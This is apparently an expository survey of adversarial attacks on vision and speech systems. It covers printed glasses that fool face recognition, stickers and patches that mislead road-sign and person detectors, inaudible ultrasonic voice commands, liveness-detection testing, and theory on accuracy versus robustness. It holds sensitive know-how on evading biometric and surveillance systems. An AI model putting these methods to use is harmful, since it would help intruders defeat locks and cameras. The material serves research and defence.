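Many other defences made the gradient useless to attackers without removing the network's mistakes, a failure known as gradient masking. If a network's output hardly changes when any one pixel changes slightly, the gradient is close to zero and a simple attack that relies on it fails. Slightly larger changes to the image can still cause wrong answers. An attacker can find them by designing images to fool a substitute network whose gradient is usable, then relying on those images to transfer to the defended network.

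Defensive distillation trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities given by a first, which leaves the second with very small gradients. This defense appeared to work, but Biggio and Roli report that attacks through a substitute model defeated it. They point out that their group had used essentially the same attack method on PDF detectors in 2013.

Cropping pictures before classifying them lowered the error rate on images that an attacker had already made, but it failed as a defence because an attacker who knew about the cropping could allow for it. Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) defeated other published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The defender had moved first in all these cases, so a test was informative only if the attacker could react to the defence.

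Robust accuracy is a less reliable measurement than benchmark accuracy because testing a network with an attack gives only an upper limit. If a network gets 60% of pictures right under one attack, its true robust accuracy on those pictures is at most 60%, and the next attack may reduce the measured figure to zero. Repeating the same attack on more pictures doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

Biggio and Roli recommend testing a classifier against increasingly strong attacks and plotting its accuracy at each strength. A classifier that is more accurate than another on ordinary inputs may be less accurate once the changes are large enough. The plot can also reveal a faulty test. If ε, the largest change allowed to each pixel, is half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every picture the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the measured accuracy is still high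 then, the attack isn't working properly.

### Whether the same images fool people

Goodfellow argued early on that people don't share neural networks' weakness to adversarial examples. These examples transfer between very different models, so if human brains made similar mistakes, images designed to fool networks would fool people too. Since the altered panda image still looks like a panda to us, he concluded that our brains must work differently in this respect.

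Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered images to fool many neural networks at once and showed them to people for a fraction of a second. The changes influenced people's answers, so human vision is not completely immune to such attacks when there is too little time for a second look.

Goodfellow no longer treats human judgement as the standard of correctness. People make mistakes and see illusions too, and he would like a recognition system to be harder to fool than a person.

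Researchers can't easily run a fair test of whether people or networks are easier to fool. They can calculate a network's gradient but not a person's, so they can only test people with images designed to fool networks. People might be vulnerable to other changes that nobody knows how to find. The difficulty of finding them is a form of protection, because an attacker can copy a face recognition program and practise on it millions of times but can't do the same with a border guard.

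## Attack experiments through cameras and microphones

Someone trying to fool a face recognition camera can change only their own appearance, not the picture, and the camera then alters the image in its own way. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a network with digital photographs of faces by changing pixels by an average of only 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. Printing an altered image and scanning it back in changed pixels by an average of 22.9 steps. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out, but printers can't reproduce every colour and cameras blur fine detail, which can erase the pattern designed to fool the network.

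Distance and angle also make these attacks harder. A sign covers only a quarter as many pixels at ten metres as at five, so the camera merges neighbouring parts of any pattern on it. Sunlight and shade change the pattern's colours. Echoes cause similar problems for attacks through microphones. A sound that bounces off a wall and travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives 10 milliseconds later and overlaps with the next part of the recording.

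### Designing for many views at once

Attackers can allow for these changes by simulating them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, altered an image x to make a new image x′ that maximises

average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ × difference between t(x′) and t(x) ]

The variable t stands for one set of viewing conditions, such as an angle, distance and brightness. At each step, the program draws new conditions at random and follows the gradient averaged over them. The weight λ sets the penalty for visible changes.

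Suppose one pattern gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99 from the front but only 0.01 from the side, and another gives it 0.6 from both. The average logarithms of these probabilities are about −2.3 and −0.5, so the method selects the second pattern, although it is less effective from the front.

Researchers tested a physical attack on an ImageNet network whose weights they knew. They 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball in plastic, each with a surface pattern designed to fool the network, and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as some other wrong object in 16, and correctly in two. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs and correctly in ten. When the objects had ordinary surfaces, the network classified both correctly in every photograph.

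Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally has to change an object more to work under a wider range of viewing conditions. The resulting pattern is therefore easier for people to see than one that only has to work on a single image file.

### Printed glasses against face recognition

Sharif and colleagues put their patterns on glasses frames, where bright colours look less suspicious than on skin. They designed each pair to work on a set of photographs of the wearer, with the frames slightly shifted and tilted. They also favoured smooth patterns in colours their inkjet printer could reproduce. A pair cost about 22 cents to print.

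The two networks under attack shared most of their layers with a network that scored 98.95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, above the human score for cropped faces. One of the two could identify ten people and the other 143. The researchers knew all the weights of both.

Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. They took 30 to 50 photographs in each session. The table separates evasion, where the network only has to name someone other than the wearer, from impersonation, where it has to name a particular person chosen at random. For the last column, the network's confidence also had to pass a threshold that the researchers considered practical.

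| Network and wearer | Evaded recognition | Taken for the chosen person | The same, above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, wearer A | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| Ten people, wearer B | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| Ten people, wearer C | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people, wearer A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people, wearer B | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people, wearer C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Evading recognition was easier than impersonation, because any wrong name counted as success. Even so, wearer C could not fool the ten-person network with normal-sized frames and had to wear larger ones. Sharif and colleagues suggest that the network associated glasses with him, since he was the only one who wore them in its training photographs.

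With this threshold, the ten-person network rejected every ordinary impostor in the tests and accepted 92% of genuine users. But it also accepted wearers A and B in about half and three-quarters of their photographs, respectively. A false match rate measured on people who aren't trying to cheat therefore did not indicate how well the glasses would work.

The experiment amounts to only six attempts at impersonation, because photographs from one session look much alike. Four of the six usually worked. The networks also chose from a fixed list of names, whereas a phone compares the embedding of the face in front of it with the embedding of its owner's face. Sharif and colleagues point out that a success rate of one in six might get an attacker past a door that allows unlimited attempts, but not one that limits them.

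The researchers also attacked Face++, a commercial service whose weights they didn't know. They trained it to recognise ten people, then used only the names and confidence scores it returned to search for glasses that would make it mistake one person for another. All four impersonations they attempted succeeded, with the average number of queries ranging from 25 to 134 per impersonation. The service's limit of 50,000 free queries a month was too high to prevent this. The researchers only added these glasses to digital photographs and didn't test printed ones.

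In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues reported improved glasses for evading recognition and for impersonating other people. *FACESEC*, a test of five face recognition systems, found that an attacker without full knowledge of a system gains much more from knowing the network's design than from knowing its training data. A manufacturer that builds on a published design may therefore help attackers considerably, even if it keeps its training photographs private.

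### Stop signs and the dispute over moving cameras

A car's camera captures a road sign from many distances in a few seconds, and some researchers thought this would make attacks on signs harmless. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) altered photographs of stop signs, printed them and tested YOLO, a widely used object detector, on them. From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered by the most effective attack. From one and a half metres, the attack made almost no difference, as YOLO detected 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of the altered ones.

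They then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO almost always recognised the altered signs. In one run it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would still stop.

These attacks were weak because the researchers had not designed the patterns for more than one distance. They also acknowledged that much of their method was aimed at parts of YOLO's output unrelated to stop signs. The result showed only that existing attacks failed, as with the defences that seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack.

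Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed attack patterns to work from many distances and angles. They used either a poster covering the whole road sign or a few stickers meant to resemble graffiti. They tested two networks whose weights they knew, one trained on American road signs and the other on German signs and American stop signs. They counted an attack as successful only if the network classified the stop sign as a particular speed limit sign.

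| Alteration and network | Still camera, 15 positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers spelling out words, American signs | 67% | – |
| Black and white blocks, American signs | 100% | 85% |
| Black and white blocks, German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The still camera stood between 1.5 and 12 metres from the sign, at angles of up to 60 degrees. The car drove at up to 20 miles an hour, and the researchers checked every tenth frame of the video. The network trained on German signs had recognised 99.4% of 181 ordinary photographs of stop signs, but the stickers made it classify the stop sign as the chosen speed limit from 12 of the 15 positions.

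In October 2017 Lu's group ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos from this experiment. They reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each picture to the sign by hand before giving it to the network, which removes most of the variation in size. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern's position within the box can vary slightly each time.

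The objection was sound, but it applied only to that attack, and Lu's group said explicitly that they were not claiming detectors were immune. Two months later, three of the group's four members, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, built an attack that worked, described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They used videos from a camera approaching stop signs to design three patterns for the whole face of a sign. They then put the printed patterns on a real sign and filmed it while driving past. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN detected each altered sign and an unaltered one nearby.

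| Pattern | Altered sign | Unaltered sign |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 58% |
| Second | 43% | 48% |
| Third, with the most extreme changes | 37% | 74% |

All three patterns worked when the researchers pasted them into video files, but only the most extreme one clearly worked on the road. The comparison may understate that pattern's effect, because the unaltered signs were smaller and harder to detect. The researchers concluded that a detector's search for the object acts as "a form of natural defense". Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed.

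They also found that patterns designed for many views were harder to remove. Shrinking and enlarging the pictures restored detection in all ten that had tiny changes designed for a single image, but in very few of those that had large changes designed for many views. Their explanation is that tiny changes rely on many small effects adding up, which any processing disturbs, while large changes form a pattern that the network recognises.

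*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, showed that stickers could also fool an object detector, YOLO v2, which considers 1,805 possible boxes in each picture. The attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability among these boxes, because a high probability in one box is enough for YOLO v2 to detect the sign. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign, at distances of up to nine metres.

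| Alteration and detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85% | 63.5% |
| The same poster, Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The attack therefore also worked on a detector it wasn't designed for, though much less well outdoors. Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles for future work, so the experiment did not fully answer Lu's original argument.

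Whether such a sign would endanger a car depends on how the car combines frames. If the detector misses the sign in 72.5% of frames, a majority vote would usually miss it too. A car that stopped after a single detection would miss the sign less often. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss it in ten frames out of ten only 4% of the time, although neighbouring frames look alike, so misses tend to occur together. But a car that reacts to a single frame is easier to stop with a false sign, and Eykholt and colleagues had preliminary success with stickers that made YOLO v2 detect stop signs where there were none.

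*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) tested attacks in a more realistic setup, with software that tracks each object from frame to frame. Tracking made attacks harder, but carefully designed ones still worked reliably. Lu's group was therefore right that a moving camera defeats patterns designed for one view, but wrong to suggest that the whole problem might prove a curiosity.

The adversarial changes that still worked on the road in these experiments were plainly visible, and the attacker relied on passers-by mistaking them for graffiti or a faded sign. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), a review of a decade of research, describes adversarial changes as imperceptible to human eyes, which can mislead. An attacker can also leave the sign alone and put a dotted sticker on the camera, as *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes.

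YOLO v2 dates from 2016 and Faster R-CNN from 2015, so their failure rates don't indicate how often the detectors in cars on sale in 2026 would fail. A driving system may also combine cameras with maps or other sensors, and these experiments included neither.

### Patches that hide people

A patch is a small printed area that the attacker can change freely without altering anything around it. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys and colleagues designed patches to hide people from detectors. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), YOLO did not detect people carrying the printed patch. Hiding people is harder than hiding a stop sign, because stop signs all look alike and people differ in clothes, build and posture.

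The survey also describes an earlier patch by Liu and colleagues that, at any position in the image, made YOLO miss the objects around it. The patch reduced YOLO's mean average precision across categories from 65.70% to 0.02%. Distance and lighting can weaken a printed patch, so its effect on a real camera could be much smaller.

Hiding from a face detector can defeat a whole surveillance system, because even an accurate matcher can't identify a face that the detector misses. Sharif and colleagues tried this on digital photographs against the Viola-Jones face detector, an older method that many products then used. They hid 19 of 20 faces by altering the skin, and all 20 when they first added accessories such as a wig, glasses and a winter hat. With the accessories, the changes needed were also much smaller, about 3 brightness steps per pixel instead of 16.

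Hiding from recognition software greatly helps a wanted person walking past a camera, though it doesn't open a face lock. A guard watching the same screen would still see them, however, and a large colourful patch might attract attention.

### Voice commands that people can't understand or hear

Speech recognisers are open to attack by anyone who can play a sound near them. Sharif and colleagues describe how, in 2016, Carlini and colleagues made sounds that people found difficult or impossible to understand but that recognisers identified as specific commands. This is possible because recognisers and people use different information. A typical recogniser of the time reduced each short slice of sound to a few dozen measurements, and many different sounds, including some that a person hears as noise, give nearly the same measurements.

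A listener may still notice the noise, even without recognising it as speech. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in *DolphinAttack* (2017) by sending commands at frequencies above human hearing. A microphone slightly distorts loud sounds, and the distortion can turn an ultrasonic signal into an ordinary command inside the device. The recogniser then transcribes the command correctly, so more accurate recognition offers no protection.

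An attacker using ultrasound needs to be close to the device or have powerful equipment, because the command weakens quickly with distance. Doubling the distance halves the strength of the ultrasound as it spreads. The distortion that produces the command inside the device grows with the square of that strength, so the command falls to a quarter. Air also absorbs high frequencies faster than low ones, and walls block them well.

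Filtering out ultrasound in software comes too late, because the microphone has already shifted the command to normal speech frequencies. A microphone that blocks ultrasound or distorts it less is a more direct remedy, but manufacturers can't add one to phones they have already sold. A device can also ask for confirmation before carrying out a risky command. A spoken question would alert an owner within earshot, but if the device accepted a spoken yes, an attacker could answer with another silent command.

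### Photographs, masks and replays

An attacker may be able to use a photograph of the owner instead of a designed pattern. A face matcher only measures how close two embeddings are, and a sharp photograph of the owner gives an embedding close to the owner's. A more accurate matcher would, if anything, accept the photograph more reliably. The same is true of voice matchers, because a good recording of the account holder contains the account holder's voice.

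A separate program therefore has to check whether the face in front of the camera is live, a task called presentation attack detection. NIST classes this as face analysis, which looks for problems with a picture, rather than face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*.

Testers score this software with two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes it accepts as live. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it rejects as fakes. A stricter threshold lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER. In a matcher, a stricter threshold similarly reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

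Testers need a separate APCER for each kind of fake. Suppose a program rejects all 98 printed photographs in a test but accepts both masks. Its combined APCER is only 2%, although its APCER for masks is 100%.

The matcher is meant to keep out strangers who show their own faces, and the detector to keep out people who show a photograph of the owner. Suppose the matcher accepts one stranger in a million and 99% of genuine users, and the detector accepts 5% of printed photographs. If a print matches as well as a live face and the two programs err independently, a thief with a photograph of the owner gets in about 5% of the time, nearly 50,000 times as often as a thief who shows his own face. Improving the matcher to one false match in a billion would not change the 5%.

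*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) is NIST's first evaluation of software that detects attempts to fool face recognition. It tested 82 passive algorithms, which judge an ordinary picture or video without using special sensors or asking the user to move. The algorithms came from 45 developers, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*. ID Tech Wire's *Aware outperforms in NIST's FATE presentation attack program* reports that the test covered nine types of attack, most of which NIST did not describe in detail. Keeping the details secret stops developers from training for the test, but it also leaves buyers unsure which attacks a good score covers.

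The best programs did very well against simple fakes. ID R&D's program accepted almost none of the printed photographs and screen replays as genuine, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test*. CyberLink's program rejected every fake in three video tests at a setting that accepted 99% of genuine users, according to ID Tech Wire's *CyberLink nabs top spot in FATE's video convenience category*. A perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures. A program that misses 1% of fakes on average still has about a 5% chance of catching every fake in a test of 300.

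Realistic silicone masks were much harder to detect. Alice, a Spanish-founded vendor, was one of only three developers whose software rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users in that test, according to a Biometric Update article based on the company's announcement. The article says software with a higher rejection rate isn't practical to use. Alice has a product to sell, and both the ranking and the emphasis come from the company, but having so few successes reflects poorly on the industry as a whole.

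Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combining several detectors improved performance, and that the best software was good enough to catch most attempts to fool it. This gain may not hold against an attacker who studies the product, since a single change designed for the purpose can fool a whole ensemble. NIST's testers showed the same kinds of fake to 82 algorithms, so they are very unlikely to have tailored the fakes to any one algorithm's weaknesses.

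The printed glasses can get past liveness checks. Sharif and colleagues expected these checks to stop most photographs and masks, but an attacker wearing the glasses is a live person with a real face, who can blink and turn their head when asked. To keep out such an attacker, a system has to detect the glasses themselves or ask the user to take them off.

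## Mathematical results on accuracy and robustness

A network can score well on a benchmark and still fail when someone designs an input to fool it. Researchers have studied mathematically whether better training could remove this weakness or whether high accuracy makes it unavoidable. Their proofs concern simplified data, so experiments are needed to show how far the results apply to photographs.

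### Average error and error under attack

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define two error rates. Take a classifier f, an input x with correct label y, and a set of changes δ that an attacker may make. With P for probability over inputs from the benchmark's source,

average error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

error under attack = P[ some allowed δ makes f(x + δ) ≠ y ]

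Robust accuracy is one minus the error under attack. If the attacker may leave the input unchanged (δ = 0), every ordinary mistake also counts as an error under attack, so error under attack is at least as large as average error.

A low average error does not give a useful upper bound on error under attack. Suppose every picture from some source has only even brightness values. A classifier labels these pictures correctly but gives a wrong answer whenever any pixel has an odd value. Its average error is zero, but an attacker can make it fail every time by changing one pixel by one brightness step.

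Real networks can come close to this extreme. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a network that classified 93.81% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. When they changed each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, its accuracy fell to 0.00%.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Sometimes the most accurate classifier is necessarily easy to fool. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, a number that equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with variance 1 and a mean slightly on the side of the correct class, such as 2y/√d.

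With 10,000 weak features, each feature's mean is 0.02 from zero, and a single weak feature gives the right answer 50.8% of the time. Their average is much more reliable because the random variation mostly cancels out. The average has a mean of 2y/√d and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its sign is wrong only when chance moves it more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction. A classifier that uses the average is therefore right 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

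If an attacker shifts every feature by 4/√d towards the wrong class, which is 0.04 in this example, the mean of the weak features moves from 2y/√d to −2y/√d, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. The strong feature still gives the right answer 95% of the time, because a shift smaller than 1 can't change its sign. The shift is smaller than 1 whenever d is greater than 16.

No other way of combining the features avoids the problem. After the attack, an input of class +1 has weak features just like those of class −1, while its strong feature usually still points to +1. An ordinary input of class −1 looks the same in the 5% of cases where its strong feature is wrong. A classifier has to give both inputs the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

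If a classifier misclassifies only 1% of ordinary inputs, it must get at least four-fifths of the 5% with a misleading strong feature right. Under attack, it is then right at most a fifth of the time when the strong feature is correct, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.2 × 95%, or 19%. At an ordinary accuracy of 96%, the limit is 76%. More training data doesn't raise these limits.

Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks may beat people on some benchmarks by using fragile features that people ignore. If so, some of the features that raised machines' accuracy above the human baseline also made them easier to fool. Consistent with this, when they gave a simple classifier of handwritten digits more of the weakly informative pixels, its ordinary accuracy rose but its robust accuracy fell.

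### Features that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary photographs also contain such features. They treat a feature f(x) as any number calculated from the picture, adjusted so that its average is zero. It is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

and it is robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed change:

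average of [ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

In the artificial task above, the average of the weak features is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

To test this, the researchers altered CIFAR-10 training pictures slightly so that an ordinary network put them in a wrong category, then relabelled them with that category. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. In one version, every picture from the same original category received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. A new network that learned only the visible shapes would then label unaltered pictures of dogs as cats and score close to zero.

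The new network classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten categories. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, the score was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The changes that fooled the first network must therefore contain information that helps to classify real pictures.

This also helps to explain why attacks made for one network can fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. Attacks made for the original network worked most often on the designs that learned most from these pictures, as expected if those designs rely on the same fragile features as the original network.

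Useful features aren't the only cause. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples by Nakkiran that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the weakness to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. If that is right, part of the weakness comes from how networks store features rather than from the pictures.

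### Rare mistakes in many dimensions

Another explanation is that a few ordinary mistakes are enough to leave almost every input close to a misclassified one. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* by having a network tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3.

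After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack still found misclassified points on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack moved points only along the sphere, so the inputs it found were as valid as any in the training data.

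This is possible because almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. If a classifier makes mistakes on a share μ of the inner sphere, they are furthest from typical points when they form a single cap around a pole. Even then, the average distance to a mistake is roughly

z / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off a share μ of a bell curve. For a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, z is 2.33 and the distance is about 0.10. For an error rate of one in 10 million, z is 5.2 and the distance is 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer would increase the distance an attacker has to cover by a factor of only about 2.2.

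The bound does not apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes, and such a classifier exists for the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues found one by training a simpler network on an unlimited supply of new points. When they trained the same design on only a million points, an attack could again find mistakes. They also started this network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find mistakes, because the loss measured the average and not the worst case. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, with or without an attack.

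Real pictures aren't spread evenly over a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covered 1% of inputs but lay at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had mistakes at an average distance of only 1.3, so its error rate alone doesn't explain why they were so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the geometry of spheres by itself probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

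Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a closer match with real networks by measuring their errors on noisy pictures. If a linear classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy versions of a picture, the distance from that picture to the nearest mistake is

σ × z

where σ is the size of the noise in each pixel value and z depends on μ as before. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the distance is 0.23. The noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values, by about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. An attacker can therefore find a mistake more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy picture.

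This formula fitted most of the pictures that Ford and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks well. For one panda picture, noise caused a particular wrong answer 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest such mistake would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong answer found a mistake at 0.024, so testing for one kind of error can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

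Because resistance to small attacks is linked to accuracy in noise, developers can easily check a defence by testing it on noisy pictures. Several published defences that only hid the gradient also failed to improve accuracy on such pictures. Passing the check doesn't prove that a defence is secure. A defence that fails it may still help, since one adversarially trained digit network resisted small attacks better without becoming more accurate in noise.

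### Too little data or too small a network

A network may also be vulnerable because it was trained on too few examples. Schmidt and colleagues studied two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite centres in d dimensions. They chose the spread so that a classifier could reach 99% ordinary accuracy from a single example.

That classifier uses the numbers in the example as its weights, and most of each weight is random. On ordinary inputs the random parts largely cancel out, but an attacker can choose the sign of each change so that they all add up. Averaging more examples makes the random parts smaller. For an attack that changes each number by up to a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for 99% robust accuracy grows in proportion to

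ε² × √d

A model whose inputs contain 100 times as many numbers needs about ten times as many training examples to withstand attack. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with substantially fewer examples, no learning method does much better than guessing under attack.

Experiments support this explanation. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues trained on attacked pictures withstood the attack on 93% of its training pictures but on only 44% of new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the importance of the amount of training data, and attributes poor results to the difficulty of learning a robust classifier that works on new inputs.

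A classifier needs less data for handwritten digits because their pixels are nearly all black or white. If it first rounds each pixel to black or white, a small change to the image has no effect. Schmidt and colleagues showed that this rounding removes the need for extra examples in a model with only two possible values per feature. A defence that works on digits may therefore fail on photographs of faces, which contain many intermediate shades.

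The task with one strong feature shows that more data doesn't always help. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves for two simple kinds of data that extra examples can widen the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard models before narrowing it. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves, also in a simplified model, that adding hard examples to adversarial training raises ordinary accuracy on hard test inputs but lowers robust accuracy on them.

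Network size may be another limit. Bubeck and Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), considered networks that fit noisy training labels more closely than the real pattern in the data allows. Such a network must partly memorise its examples. Let L be the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input changes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that

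L ≥ √(n × d / p)

for n training examples with d numbers each and a network with p weights. A network with few weights can memorise the examples only by changing its output sharply between them, which gives an attacker an opening.

ImageNet has about 1.2 million training pictures, and AlexNet takes 150,528 numbers from each as input. AlexNet has 60 million weights, which makes the right-hand side about 55. Lowering it to 1 would take about 180 billion weights. These figures show only how the limit changes with size, because the full formula in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) also multiplies the right-hand side by a factor smaller than 1/500.

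The original proof also assumes noisy labels and inputs that are spread out in a particular way. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the assumption about the inputs but still requires noisy labels. The 2026 work extends the law to networks with several outputs and to training examples that are not independent. Every version of the law sets only a minimum requirement, so a large network can still be easy to fool.

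A comparison by Yang and colleagues fits the law. They trained a smaller and a larger network on handwritten digits in the ordinary way. The smaller network had an ordinary accuracy of 99.2% and the larger one 99.5%, but under the same attack their accuracy was 60% and 86%. A buyer who looked only at the benchmark scores would have seen hardly any difference between them.

### Do real classes leave room for both?

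Yang and colleagues object that accuracy and robustness need not conflict for real pictures. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the distance between the closest training pictures from different classes with the largest change researchers usually allow an attacker. It leaves out a few duplicate or very noisy pictures.

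| Pictures | Usual limit on the attack | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Some ImageNet categories | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If every pair of pictures from different classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that makes no errors under attacks smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible picture. An attacker who changes a picture by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on attack size.

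Tsipras and colleagues analysed a task in which the classes overlap, so their proof doesn't apply to pictures that are this far apart. This is a good answer to the claim that robustness must reduce accuracy. But building the perfect classifier requires knowing every possible picture in each class, and Yang and colleagues could measure only the pictures in the datasets. They acknowledge that other pictures from the same source may be closer together.

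The distances may also make the task look easier than it is. Almost any two photographs differ greatly at some pixel, even two photographs of the same dog, so a large distance between classes doesn't mean that a network can easily learn the boundary between them. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found that only eight of 13 other datasets were fully separated, and that in the worst case about a third of the examples would have to be removed to separate the classes.

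Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to existing training methods, and show that these can be improved. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with TRADES, a method that penalises sharp changes in the output near each training picture. The network was 84.5% accurate on ordinary pictures and 48.6% accurate under attack. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised these figures to 84.7% and 52.3%. Ordinary accuracy was still nine points below that of the undefended network, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist without anyone knowing how to train it.

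Their guarantee also covers only small changes to each pixel. Printed glasses and stickers change the pixels in a few areas by much more than 0.106, so the guarantee does not cover an impostor who uses them.

### Reused mistakes and the break-even point

Average error matters even less if an attacker can send the same input repeatedly. An attacker who finds an input that a copy of the system misclassifies can use it on the real system and succeed every time, whether the average error is 2% or one in a billion.

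Goodfellow suggests preferring models that vary their answers to the same input, so that an input that fools them once won't fool them every time. This slows an attacker but may not stop one. If an input fools such a model 30% of the time and the results are independent, the attacker needs about 3.3 tries on average.

The break-even point of about 7.1% that Goodfellow gives for an ImageNet defence follows from a simple formula. If all errors cost the same, a more robust but less accurate model is the better choice once the share of attacks exceeds

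points lost / (points lost + points gained)

In the artificial task, relying on the strong feature instead of the average of the weak ones lowers ordinary accuracy by 2.7 points and raises accuracy under attack by 92.7, so it improves overall accuracy once attacks make up just under 3% of inputs. Compared with the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the TRADES network with dropout loses 9.1 points of ordinary accuracy and gains 52.3 points under attack, so it is more accurate overall once attacks make up about 15% of inputs.

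Goodfellow assumes in his calculation that both models face the same share of attacks, though he notes that attackers may prefer the weaker one. If 12% of the inputs to the undefended CIFAR-10 network are attacks, but only 2% of those to the robust one, the robust network is more accurate overall, at 84.0% compared with 82.6%, even though both shares are below the break-even point.

The calculation suits a system such as a content filter, where each error does limited harm, but it is a poor guide for a lock, which a single successful attack may open. Even the TRADES network with dropout failed on 47.7% of attacked pictures, so an attacker who kept altering new pictures would cause a mistake after about two attempts on average.

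## Records from systems in use

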